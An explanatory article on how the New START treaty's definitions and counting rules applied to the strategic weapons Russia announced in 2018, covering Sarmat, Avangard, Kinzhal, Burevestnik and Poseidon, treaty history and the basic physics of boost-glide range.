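# Russia's new strategic weapons and the definitions of the New START treaty

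## New START and the weapons Russia announced in 2018

New START, short for New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. The term in the text for the weapons it covered is "strategic offensive arms". The treaty was in force from February 2011 to February 2026, and by the end it was the last arms control agreement between the two countries. It limited only three classes of delivery system, which the negotiators had defined in 2010: land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers.

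On 1 March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced a set of new Russian weapons, most of them nuclear. Some but not all fell within New START's classes of weapons, and people have argued ever since about how much that mattered.

### Strategic weapons and what carries them

In arms control, "strategic" mostly refers to range. A strategic nuclear weapon can strike the other side's homeland from very far away, which for the United States and Russia means across an ocean or over the Arctic. Shorter-range weapons, meant for a war in one region, are called "theatre", "tactical" or "non-strategic". Explosive power does not determine whether a weapon is strategic, since some short-range bombs are more powerful than some warheads on intercontinental missiles.

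The distinction between strategic and non-strategic weapons reflects the geography of the two countries that invented it. A Russian missile that can reach Berlin but not Chicago is non-strategic. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026), a commentary from a London defence think tank, argues that the treaty as a whole did little to constrain the Russian weapons that most directly threaten Europe. The treaty also did not cover American fighter aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, such as the F-15 and F-35.

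An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket with a range that the treaty sets at more than 5,500 km. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, then the payload coasts, mostly through space, and falls towards its target like a thrown stone. "Ballistic" refers to this unpowered path. ICBMs are kept in underground silos or on large trucks. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) works the same way but is launched from a tube in a submarine. A heavy bomber is an aircraft that can fly intercontinental distances with nuclear bombs or cruise missiles. Cruise missiles are small pilotless aircraft that use wings and an engine to fly to the target.

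The top of a ballistic missile holds one or more reentry vehicles, the heat-resistant shells that carry nuclear weapons back down through the atmosphere. A large missile can carry ten or more and send each to a different target, so the number of missiles a country owns is a fairly poor measure of how many targets it can hit.

### Why treaties counted launchers

Limits on warheads themselves are hard to verify, because a warhead fits in any guarded storeroom and a nose cone hides it once it is on a missile. Silos, missile submarines and bombers are easier to check because they are large, take years to build and show up in satellite pictures.

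Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, reports that analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies examined commercial images from June 2026 of a missile base at Uzhur, in Siberia. They found a vehicle for lowering missile sections into a silo, with its platform raised and empty. Nearby was a crane of a type that Russian crews have used to install payloads. The analysts concluded that a new missile had probably gone into the silo. Such images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

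Under the START treaty of 1991, New START's predecessor, each side calculated the other's warheads instead of counting them directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), each side counted the other's silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, assumed that every working launcher held a working missile, and credited each missile with a fixed number of warheads. A missile credited with ten warheads counted as ten even if it carried six, so the total was a maximum rather than the actual number.

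Under New START, the two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and inspectors checked the lists. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of them, inspectors could go to an operating base, choose one missile and count its reentry vehicles. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles to protect secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide weapons from them.

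Even the warhead count started from the delivery system. Inspectors went to a declared base, picked a declared missile and counted the warheads on it. A warhead in storage did not count. Neither did a warhead on a vehicle outside the three classes, because inspectors had no declared launcher through which to find it.

### The limits and the treaty's dates

The treaty set three central limits for each side:

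- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, taken together
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed

"Deployed" means roughly "ready for use", so a deployed missile is one in an operational launcher. The 800 limit also covered empty launchers and bombers under repair, so that neither country could keep a large reserve and quickly arm it after leaving the treaty. Within the limits, each country could choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers.

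Under the 1,550-warhead limit, each actual reentry vehicle on a missile counted as one warhead, and so did each bomber, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count. The limit was still a large cut on paper. START had allowed 6,000 warheads under its own counting rules, and the looser Moscow Treaty of 2002 had allowed up to 2,200.

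Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The two countries had seven years to meet its limits, and both announced that they had done so by 5 February 2018. The treaty had a ten-year term, with one possible extension of up to five years. The two countries agreed to the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before the original term ended. Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

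The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In late September 2026, with no successor in place, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on one should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

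### The speech of 1 March 2018

Putin announced the weapons in his annual address to Russia's parliament, less than four weeks after the limits took effect and 17 days before an election in which he sought another term. Most of the two-hour speech dealt with subjects such as pensions, mortgages and roads. Putin then spent nearly thirty minutes on nuclear weapons and showed videos of them. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Weapons and Economic Woes* (2018) called this shift unexpected.

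*Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* (Coalson and Schreck, 2018) reproduces the Kremlin's transcript with notes. In the speech, Putin says Russia is building the weapons in response to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the missile defences the United States has deployed since. The 1972 treaty let each country defend only one region against ballistic missiles. The idea was that if neither country could shield itself from retaliation, both would hesitate to strike first.

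American interceptors could not stop a full Russian attack. The fear in Moscow is that a US first strike could destroy most Russian missiles on the ground, leaving few enough for the interceptors to handle. Putin linked this fear to New START. The treaty cut the number of missiles but did not limit interceptors, and in his view their growing number was gradually "devaluing" the agreement. He pointed to interceptors in Alaska, California and Romania, a site nearing completion in Poland, and 35 American warships.

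Putin's complaint about US missile defence was not new in 2018. In 2004, two years after the US withdrew from the ABM Treaty, he had promised a hypersonic weapon able to change height and course on the way to its target, and he quoted those remarks in 2018. Most of the new weapons do look like answers to missile defence. But Russia had signed New START in 2010 with a preamble stating that *current* defences did not undermine either side's offensive forces, and it needed one of the new missiles anyway to replace a Soviet model near the end of its life. Putin was also running for re-election. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* (2018) describes the display as a way to hype an American threat when he had little to offer the average Russian. These motives don't exclude each other, and missile defence probably explains the weapons' designs better than it explains the timing of the announcement or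 the videos.

Putin said in the speech that American defences were built mainly against weapons on ballistic paths, and that Russia had therefore turned to weapons that do not follow such paths. Two of New START's three classes consisted of ballistic missiles, so a weapon designed to get around the interceptors was also likely to fit the treaty's classes badly, whether or not Russia intended that. Putin said that all the work stayed within existing arms control agreements.

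### The five weapons

Cooper's *Russia's Invincible Weapons* (2018) lists six systems in the order in which Putin presented them. The sixth was a laser of unspecified purpose, which is irrelevant to a treaty about missiles and bombers. Later lists often drop the laser and add Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile with a range of about 500 km. Хартия'97's *Ядерное фиаско Кремля* (2026), a Russian translation of a Newsweek article, does this, although Putin did not mention Tsirkon in the speech. Tsirkon's range is far too short for a strategic weapon, so only the first five systems on Cooper's list remain to be considered.

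**Sarmat** is a silo-based ICBM weighing more than 200 tonnes, built to replace the Soviet Voevoda, which Western governments call the SS-18. Estimates of its load range from ten to fifteen warheads. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), Russia first planned to introduce it in 2018 but then had years of manufacturing problems and failed tests. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (2026) counts two confirmed successful full flights, in April 2022 and May 2026, with at least three failures between them. Analysts think the missile placed in the silo at Uzhur was a Sarmat. If they are right, it was installed about four months after New START, which would have counted it, expired.

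**Avangard** is a glide vehicle. An ICBM accelerates it to more than twenty times the speed of sound, and it then steers as it glides through the upper atmosphere to its target. Russia showed it to American treaty inspectors in November 2019 and, according to press accounts, began deploying it the next month.

**Kinzhal** is a missile launched from a MiG-31K fighter. Putin said it could fly at ten times the speed of sound, travel over 2,000 km, and carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Of the five weapons, it fits the missile-defence rationale least well because it cannot cross an ocean, though it might threaten interceptor sites in Europe.

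**Burevestnik** is a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. Because conventional fuel does not limit its range, it could in theory fly 23,000 km or more at low altitude and by an indirect route. It had no name at the time of the speech, and Putin said he was awaiting suggestions from the Defence Ministry.

**Poseidon**, also unnamed in the speech, is an underwater drone or very large torpedo with nuclear propulsion and a nuclear warhead, able to cross an ocean at great depth. It was not a complete surprise, since Arms Control Wonk's collection *Putin's wonder weapons* includes a November 2015 article about it, under the names Status-6 and Kanyon. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry Poseidon, was on sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026.

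The last column of the table follows *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (Melamed and Rusten, 2019), a weapon-by-weapon paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

| Weapon | What it is | How it travels | Counted by New START? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Heavy ICBM | By rocket, then on a ballistic path through space | Yes |
| Avangard | Hypersonic glide vehicle | On an ICBM, then gliding through the upper atmosphere | Yes, through its booster |
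| Kinzhal | Air-launched missile | Under a fighter aircraft, then by rocket at hypersonic speed | No |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Through the air at low altitude | No |
| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo | Under water at great depth | No |

The three weapons are marked "No" for different reasons. Kinzhal lacks strategic range, and Melamed and Rusten argue that the treaty was never meant to cover such weapons, just as it was never meant to cover the F-35. Burevestnik and Poseidon have more than enough range, but they are marked "No" because neither is a ballistic missile or a bomber.

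## How the treaty counted weapons, with Sarmat and Kinzhal as test cases

The negotiators of New START never defined "strategic offensive arms", although the phrase appears in the treaty's full title and throughout its articles. The 1991 START treaty also left the term undefined. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an official American commentary prepared for the Senate, gives only a rough explanation, in which "strategic" generally means intercontinental range and "offensive" distinguishes the weapons from defences such as anti-missile interceptors.

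Article III of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* names every model of ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber that existed on the day of signature. Russia's list has five ICBM models, four SLBM models and two bombers, the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160. The American list includes two ICBMs that had already left service, Minuteman II and Peacekeeper, because some of their silos were still standing. An annex called the Protocol defines 90 terms so that future replacements for the listed models fall into the same classes.

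The treaty had no catch-all class for other weapons of intercontinental range, so a weapon that met none of its definitions did not count toward the totals. The closest provision was a clause that let either side raise a "new kind" of arm for discussion, and the two governments later disagreed about what it required.

With a closed list, each side knows what it must declare, inspectors know what to look for, and nobody has to argue about what a weapon is for. But the list covers only the weapons its drafters thought of.

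### The definitions

Most of the treaty's definitions depend on other definitions. An ICBM has to be a ballistic missile. A heavy bomber has to be a bomber, a bomber has to be an airplane, and an airplane has to be an aircraft. A weapon has to meet every definition in the chain to qualify as an ICBM or a heavy bomber.

| Term | Core of the definition |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | A missile that delivers a weapon and "has a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path" |
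| ICBM | "a land-based ballistic missile with a range in excess of 5,500 kilometers" |
| SLBM | A ballistic missile with a range over 600 km, of a type "contained in, or launched from, a submarine" |
| Cruise missile | An unmanned, self-propelled missile that flies by "aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path" |
| Bomber | An airplane of a type "equipped for bombs or air-to-surface missiles" |
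| Heavy bomber | A bomber of a type that has a range over 8,000 km or is "equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs" |
| Reentry vehicle | The part of a missile's front section that survives reentry and delivers the weapon |
| Warhead | "a unit of account" for the 1,550 limit |

An ALCM is an air-launched cruise missile, and "long-range" means a range of more than 600 km. Cruise missiles appear in the table only because they affected how the treaty counted bombers. New START did not limit cruise missiles themselves, whether launched from the ground, ships or aircraft.

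According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the 5,500 km threshold for ICBMs is the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of Russia. It also matched the upper limit in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The 600 km threshold for SLBMs excluded short-range naval missiles. The definition of an ALCM includes a cut-off date at the end of 1986 to exclude the Tomahawk, an American naval cruise missile that had flown from an aircraft in earlier tests.

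The phrase "of a type, any one of which" recurs in the Protocol and means that a single example can classify a whole model. If one missile of a model has ever been in a submarine, every missile of that model is an SLBM, and the same rule applies to aircraft that meet the test for a heavy bomber. Neither side could therefore keep a weapon out of the count by promising that it had a different job from others of its model. Heavy bombers had an exception, since only those equipped for nuclear weapons counted. The United States used this exception for the B-1B, which it was converting to carry only conventional weapons.

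Much of this wording was older than New START. The US State Department's *Definitions Annex* to the 1991 START treaty defines "ballistic missile" and "bomber" in exactly the same words. So when people tested Russia's new weapons against the definitions in 2018, some of the text was 27 years old and had been written with Soviet and American forces at the end of the Cold War in mind.

### Ten on a missile, sixteen on a bomber

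New START counted each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, even if the vehicle carried a conventional weapon. Decoys and ballast on a nuclear-armed missile did not count, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that they were not nuclear.

The same method would have counted every bomber as zero, since bombers are normally kept unloaded, although crews can arm one in hours or days. The negotiators compromised on one warhead per bomber. The United States argued that bombers are too slow to be well suited to a surprise attack, so a treaty can treat them leniently. That argument is strategically reasonable, but the counting rule makes the 1,550 figure a poor guide to how many weapons each side could deliver.

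For example, Russia declared the Voevoda, the heavy ICBM that Sarmat is to replace, with ten warheads under START. The Tu-95MS16, a version of the Tu-95 bomber, could carry six cruise missiles inside and ten under its wings.

| | Weapons carried | Toward the 700 | Toward the 1,550 | Toward the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voevoda with ten reentry vehicles | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 (its silo) |
| Voevoda with five reentry vehicles | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 (its silo) |
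| Tu-95MS16 with a full load | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten of these missiles at full load would count as 100 warheads toward Russia's limit of 1,550. Ten of the bombers would count as 10, though they could carry 160 weapons.

These aircraft were designed to carry 16 weapons, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that they lost their wing mountings at some point and that the modernised version can carry 14. The difference did not affect the treaty count, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead whatever its load. The Bulletin estimates that Russia has roughly 60 bombers in total, able to carry more than 650 weapons. Under New START, they would have counted as at most 60 warheads.

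Under START's fixed numbers, the Voevoda in the middle row would still have counted as ten. Under New START, removing reentry vehicles from a missile lowered its count, and the Bulletin estimates that Russia did this with its Voevodas to stay under 1,550. However, the removed vehicles can be put back. By the same estimate, Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by fully loading its existing missiles and bombers, though this might take years for the ICBMs.

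### New types, and when a missile began to count

A replacement missile could be a "new type", and the Protocol has an exact test for it. The missile had to differ from every type already declared in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the kind of propellant in any stage
- the length of the missile without its front section, or of its first stage, by more than 3%
- the diameter of its first stage, by more than 3%

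The 3% comes from the margin that inspectors allowed when measuring missiles. On a 30-metre missile, it is 90 cm. A country could declare a missile with smaller differences a "variant" of the older type.

Everything on the list concerns the rocket. Both sides measured length without the front section, so putting a new payload, such as a glide vehicle like Avangard, on an old rocket did not make it a new type.

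The treaty counted new types of missile because they still met the definition of an ICBM or SLBM. The owner of a new type also had to notify the other side of the missile's technical characteristics and show it at an "exhibition", where foreign inspectors could check the measurements.

Under Article III, a new ICBM became "subject to" the treaty when it first left the factory, a silo when its door was first installed and closed, and a heavy bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building. The rules on notification and location applied from then on, but this alone did not make a missile count toward the central limits.

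The Protocol's category for missiles in development is the "prototype", an ICBM or SLBM of a new type that its owner has launched no more than 20 times and for which it has deployed no launchers. Prototypes were non-deployed missiles, which New START's central limits did not cover. This was meant to let each country change or cancel a programme before the missile counted towards its limits. Russia's Yars ICBM had been a prototype under START, and Russia put it on New START's list of existing types in 2010.

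### Sarmat, a counted missile that New START hardly ever counted

Sarmat meets every part of the ICBM definition. It is based on land, it flies a ballistic path, and its range is far above the 5,500 km threshold. Shoaib cites a Western estimate of about 11,000 miles, or nearly 18,000 km.

Russia is expected to put Sarmat into up to 46 silos that now belong to the Voevoda force. With ten warheads each, 46 missiles would have taken up 460 of the 1,550 warheads the treaty allowed, the same as 46 fully loaded Voevodas. With fifteen each, the highest figure Russia has given, they would have taken up 690, and Russia would have had to remove the extra 230 from other missiles or from its bombers. New START constrained Sarmat only through this count, because it set no limit on a missile's weight or the power of its weapons. In May 2026 Putin said that Sarmat's payload had more than four times the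 explosive yield of any Western equivalent, but even if that is true, it would not have changed the count.

Whether Sarmat was a new type or a variant of the Voevoda depended on measurements that Russia never presented to American inspectors. The distinction mattered little, because a deployed Sarmat would have counted the same way in either case.

Sarmat hardly ever reached the point of being counted, because it kept failing in tests. The first full flight, in April 2022, succeeded. American officials said a second attempt, in February 2023, probably failed. In September 2024, a Sarmat blew up at Plesetsk, the test range in northern Russia. *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* (Mutalov, 2024) describes satellite images from 21 September that show a large crater where the launch silo had been. The satellite company Maxar inferred from the damage that the missile had exploded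 shortly after ignition or launch.

With the Plesetsk silo gone, testing moved to the Dombarovsky missile base near the town of Yasny, in the Orenburg region. A missile launched from a silo there on 28 November 2025 failed early in its flight. Video shows its first-stage engine failing after about seven seconds, and the missile then tumbling and catching fire. Outside analysts identified it as a Sarmat mainly by elimination. It left the silo before its engine lit, unlike the ICBM that carries Avangard, and a Voevoda was unlikely because Russia had apparently not test-fired one since 2013. The Arms Control Association includes the launch among Sarmat's failures.

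Sarmat therefore remained a prototype for almost the whole time New START was in force. The number of known launches was far below 20, and in March 2026, a month after the treaty expired, the Bulletin still reported no Sarmat in an operational silo. Silos counted toward the limit of 800 even when empty, so Russia gained no room under it by emptying Voevoda silos for rebuilding.

One Sarmat may have been an exception, counting briefly before it was fired in November 2025 from a silo at an operational missile base. Under the Protocol, a silo is a deployed launcher if it holds an ICBM and is not for testing, training or space launches. But Russia had used this silo for satellite launches until 2015 and may have listed it as a space launch facility, in which case it was not a deployed launcher. Russia stopped sending treaty data in 2023, and no public record settles whether the missile counted.

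Sarmat progressed faster after the treaty ended. Its second successful flight was on 12 May 2026. The Bulletin places the launch at Plesetsk, but the Arms Control Association and Shoaib place it at Dombarovsky, which fits better with the loss of the Plesetsk silo. The commander of Russia's missile forces told Putin that the first Sarmat regiment would be on duty at Uzhur by the end of the year. The June satellite image of Uzhur suggests that a Sarmat had gone into a silo there.

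Two successful launches are few for a missile entering service, and Shoaib notes that Russia has previously waited for three. Images from 22 October show new activity at a Dombarovsky silo, which could mean that a third launch was coming or had already happened. *Russia Prepares for Another Test of the Sarmat Intercontinental Missile* (2026), published on 7 December by the Ukrainian military outlet Militarnyi, gave 8 to 10 December as the expected launch window.

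The year-end deadline is somewhat doubtful, given earlier announcements about Sarmat. In November 2022 the head of the design bureau announced that the missile was in serial production, and a year later the state news agency TASS reported that the first regiment was on "experimental combat duty". The Bulletin found no support for the TASS report in satellite images. One or two missiles at Uzhur by the end of 2026 is plausible, but a full regiment of six working missiles seems unlikely.

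### Kinzhal and the aircraft that carry it

New START had no category for ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, such as Kinzhal. Kinzhal is not an ICBM, because ICBMs have to be based on land, or an SLBM, because it has never been on a submarine. It could have been counted only through the aircraft that carries it.

The aircraft that carries Kinzhal is usually the MiG-31K, a modified fighter. The treaty's Protocol defines a bomber as any airplane equipped for bombs or air-to-surface missiles, so the MiG-31K qualifies as a bomber. A *heavy* bomber must also meet at least one of two criteria, and the MiG-31K meets neither.

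For aircraft, the Protocol defines range as the distance an airplane can fly without refuelling on the most economical flight path while carrying 7,500 kg of weapons. The threshold is 8,000 km, and the MiG-31K is far below it. Putin gave Kinzhal's range as 2,000 km, but according to the Bulletin even that figure is the combined range of the aircraft and the missile.

**Armament.** An airplane with a shorter range still counts as a heavy bomber if it is equipped for nuclear cruise missiles that fly more than 600 km. Kinzhal can carry a nuclear warhead, but it is not a cruise missile, because a rocket motor rather than wings carries it most of the way. It closely resembles the Iskander, a short-range ballistic missile that Russia fires from trucks.

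The MiG-31K fails both tests, so New START did not count it. The second result is strange. The Kinzhal flies at ten times the speed of sound but did not make the MiG-31 a heavy bomber, whereas a slow nuclear cruise missile with a range of 700 km would have. Every MiG-31 equipped for nuclear weapons would then have counted toward each of the three central limits.

New START has no rule for counting air-launched ballistic missiles, probably because its cruise-missile criterion was copied from the 1991 START treaty. The 1991 treaty banned air-launched ballistic missiles outright, so it didn't need a rule for counting them. New START kept the criterion but dropped the ban.

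The Tu-22M3 is a closer case. It is a bomber, which the Bulletin classes as intermediate-range, and Russian state media have reported that a modernised version would carry up to four Kinzhals. The aircraft and missile would have a combined reach of up to 3,000 km. American and Soviet negotiators argued about the Tu-22M in the 1970s, when some in Washington thought it could reach the United States. They settled the dispute in 1979, when the Soviet Union promised not to give the aircraft intercontinental range. It is not on New START's list of heavy bombers, and usual estimates put its range somewhat below 8,000 km.

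The modernised version is getting a new engine that should considerably increase its range. If a single aircraft of the type had exceeded a range of 8,000 km under the treaty's measuring rules, the whole type would have been classed as heavy bombers. Each one equipped for nuclear weapons, including Kinzhal, would then have counted as one warhead, whether it carried one missile or four. This remained hypothetical, and Russia's air force has reportedly received only two of the modernised aircraft.

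Arming a Tu-160 with Kinzhals would not have changed Russia's warhead total, because the treaty listed the Tu-160 as a heavy bomber and already counted each one as a single warhead. The treaty would thus have covered the Kinzhal on a heavy bomber but not on a fighter, and the missile would have added no warheads to the total in either case.

The gap mattered little for Kinzhal, because the missile lacks strategic range. It would have mattered more for a much larger air-launched missile. In 1974 the US Air Force dropped a Minuteman ICBM from a cargo plane and fired its engine in mid-air. If anyone had built a weapon designed to launch this way, New START would have counted the plane as a heavy bomber if the plane's range was over 8,000 km. A plane with a shorter range would not have counted, even if its missile could cross an ocean.

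### A bomber without a crew

The definition of a heavy bomber excludes uncrewed planes, a second gap that no Russian weapon of 2018 used. Under the Protocol, a heavy bomber is a bomber, a bomber is an airplane, and an airplane is a powered aircraft with fixed wings. An aircraft is "any manned machine" that the air can support in flight.

An American B-2 rebuilt without a cockpit, able to fly 10,000 km, drop sixteen nuclear bombs and return to base, would be strategic in the ordinary sense, but New START would not have counted it. The treaty would not have classed it as an aircraft, so it could not have been a heavy bomber. It would not have been a cruise missile either. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the definition of cruise missiles separates them from remotely piloted airplanes. Even as a cruise missile it would not have counted, because New START did not limit cruise missiles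 in their own right.

Only an aircraft built from the start to fly without a crew would have escaped the count through this gap. Russia could not have removed a Tu-160 from the count by taking out its seats, because under Article III a heavy bomber left the treaty only through agreed procedures for conversion or elimination. The definition does not specify whether a bomber that can fly with or without a crew, an option the US Air Force considered for its new B-21, counts as manned. The sensible reading is that a type with a cockpit is manned even when it flies without a crew.

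In 1991, and even in 2010, an intercontinental bomber without a crew was a remote prospect, so the word "manned" probably seemed harmless. It also usefully distinguished airplanes from missiles. Neither country deployed such a bomber before the treaty expired, so the question never came up in practice.

### Weapons that earlier treaties banned in advance

An arms treaty can deal with a weapon that does not exist yet by counting it once it appears or by banning it before anyone builds it. New START's predecessors used such bans fairly often. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, lists several in Article IX. It never entered into force, though both countries broadly kept to it for several years. The 1991 START treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, lists its own bans in Article V.

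| Weapon | SALT II (1979) | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles that put nuclear weapons into a full or partial orbit | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Missile launchers on the seabed | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, range over 600 km | Counted, with a temporary ban to the end of 1981 | Banned | Neither banned nor counted |
| Ballistic missiles on surface ships, range over 600 km | Banned | Banned | Partly covered by a basing rule |
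| New types of heavy ICBM | Banned | Banned | No ban |

The basing rule in the fourth row is in Article IV of New START, which allowed deployed SLBM launchers only on ballistic missile submarines and so kept SLBMs off surface ships. But a missile counted as an SLBM only if one of its type had been carried in a submarine or launched from one, so the rule did not cover a missile designed only for surface ships.

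Dropping the bans fitted the 2010 treaty's approach of letting each country choose its own mix of forces. Other treaties also imposed some of the same bans. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids putting them on the ocean floor outside coastal waters. However, no other treaty replaced the dropped bans involving air-launched ballistic missiles and heavy ICBMs.

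The change may have been decisive for Kinzhal. START's ban would have applied to the missile if it flies more than 600 km on its own after release. It probably does, but Russia has published only the combined range of the missile and its aircraft, so this is not certain.

The last row of the table matters most for Sarmat. START treated an ICBM as heavy if it weighed more than 106 tonnes at launch, and Sarmat weighs more than 200. START banned testing or deploying new types of heavy ICBM, so it would have prohibited Sarmat whatever its flight path. Russia could have kept a limited number of its Voevodas but not designed a successor. New START, however, treated Sarmat like any other ICBM.

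The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Sarmat can fly over either pole, and in May 2026 Putin claimed a range of more than 35,000 km on a "suborbital" path. A missile that flew over the South Pole would avoid most American early-warning radars and interceptors, which mainly face north because the shortest route from Russia comes from that direction.

The range Putin gave would at least be enough to reach Washington from Uzhur in either direction, which is about 9,500 km over the Arctic or about 30,500 km the opposite way. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart by the shortest route, so a longer range is useful only for going the long way round.

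No known flight has shown that the missile can do this. Both of its known successful flights ended at the Kura test range in Kamchatka, and the flight of May 2026 covered only about 6,000 km. The longest test for which there is public evidence of planning would cover nearly 15,000 km and appears in a 2023 environmental study. The Bulletin suggests that the extreme range has more to do with public relations than with military need.

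A Sarmat counted the same toward New START's limits whether its route crossed the North Pole or the South Pole. A missile flying the southern route still follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, and the treaty still counted its reentry vehicles individually.

Under START, the answer would have depended on the word "suborbital". That treaty banned systems for putting nuclear weapons into even "a fraction" of an orbit. The Soviet Union had deployed such a weapon from 1969, on a rocket from the same family as the later Voevoda. A missile needs roughly the speed of a satellite to fly 35,000 km, so a very long suborbital path differs little from a fraction of an orbit, and the two governments would surely have argued about the distinction.

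When the Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system appeared in 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that it did not break the Outer Space Treaty because the weapon would come down before completing an orbit. On that reading, Russia could send a Sarmat over the South Pole without breaking any treaty now in force.

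## Avangard and the definition of a ballistic missile

Sarmat clearly fits the treaty's definition of a ballistic missile. Avangard's glider fits it poorly, because lift holds the glider up inside the atmosphere for most of its flight. The glider fits the definition of a cruise missile no better, because it has no engine. Russia nevertheless agreed that Avangard counted under New START because of the rocket that carries the glider. This reasoning worked well enough for Avangard but would have been a poor basis for counting some other gliders.

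### How a boost-glide weapon flies

The most detailed public numbers come from Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*. They simulated the HTV-2, an experimental American glider that flew in 2010 and 2011, on a Minotaur IV, a rocket derived from the Peacekeeper ICBM. The flight has six phases:

1. A rocket accelerates the glider, burns out and drops away.
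2. The glider coasts above the atmosphere under gravity alone, like any missile payload.
3. It reenters the atmosphere, much earlier than a normal warhead would.
4. It pulls up, using lift to stop its fall. In the simulation it starts this manoeuvre at 7.1 km/s and comes out of it at 6.1 km/s.
5. It glides almost level without power. The glide begins 3,100 km from the launch site, about ten minutes after launch, at an altitude of 49 km.
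6. Near the target it rolls upside down, so that lift pulls it towards the ground, and dives.

The glider's speed helps keep it up. An object moving fast enough would stay in orbit without lift. At 6 km/s the glider is much too slow to orbit, but lift has to support only about 42% of its weight. As drag slows the glider, lift has to support more of its weight, and it sinks into denser air. A glider that starts at 6 km/s has lost half its speed after 6,000 km.

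The glider turns by rolling to one side, which directs some of its lift sideways. That leaves less lift to hold it up, so it loses height and speed faster. A glider can move thousands of kilometres off its original line, but every turn shortens the total distance it can cover.

### What the lift-to-drag ratio does to range

The main measure of a glider's quality is its lift-to-drag ratio (L/D). A ratio of 2.6 means that the glider produces 2.6 units of lift for every unit of drag. In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, Acton (2015) derived that figure for the HTV-2 from US Defense Department data on its test flights.

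A short calculation shows why the ratio matters so much. In a steady glide at speed v, lift has to supply the part of the weight that speed does not offset. Per kilogram this is g − v²/r, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the Earth's radius. Drag is that amount divided by L/D, and drag is what slows the glider down. Adding up the distance covered until the speed is used up gives:

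range ≈ (L/D) × (r/2) × ln[1 / (1 − v²/gr)]

For the HTV-2's ratio and a starting speed of 6.1 km/s, the formula gives about 7,500 km. Acton's estimate for the same starting speed is also 7,500 km, and Tracy and Wright's full simulation gives 7,630 km.

| Lift-to-drag ratio | Speed at start of glide | Glide range from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.1 km/s | 2,900 km |
| 2.2 | 6.1 km/s | 6,300 km |
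| 2.6 | 5.0 km/s | 4,200 km |
| 2.6 | 6.1 km/s | 7,500 km |
| 2.6 | 7.0 km/s | 12,700 km |

Range is proportional to the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) and rises even faster with starting speed. The formula does not include the glider's mass. A heavier glider of the same shape flies a little lower, in denser air, and covers about the same distance.

Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the Pentagon's head of hypersonics research and several independent experts thought an analysis by the same two modellers was deeply flawed, partly because it relied on decade-old tests of a glider that never completed a full flight. This is a fair criticism of claims about how newer gliders perform, but it matters less for classifying Avangard. A glider better than the HTV-2 would glide further from the same start, so an even smaller share of its flight would be ballistic.

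### Ballistic arcs and late turns

A ballistic warhead that takes the most energy-efficient path to a target 8,100 km away climbs more than 1,000 km above the Earth. A missile can also fly a "depressed" trajectory, a flatter and shorter arc that takes more energy. In Tracy and Wright's simulations, the ballistic missile on the depressed trajectory arrives first. The glider arrives second because drag slows it for most of its flight, and the missile on the high arc arrives last. Avangard is therefore not especially fast for a weapon of its range.

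Avangard's low flight is more useful to Russia. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, note that the interceptors in Alaska, and those on American warships that work above the atmosphere, cannot hit anything below about 100 km. A glider stays below that height for most of its flight. The interceptors could in principle reach it during its short ballistic phase, but decoys work well in that phase.

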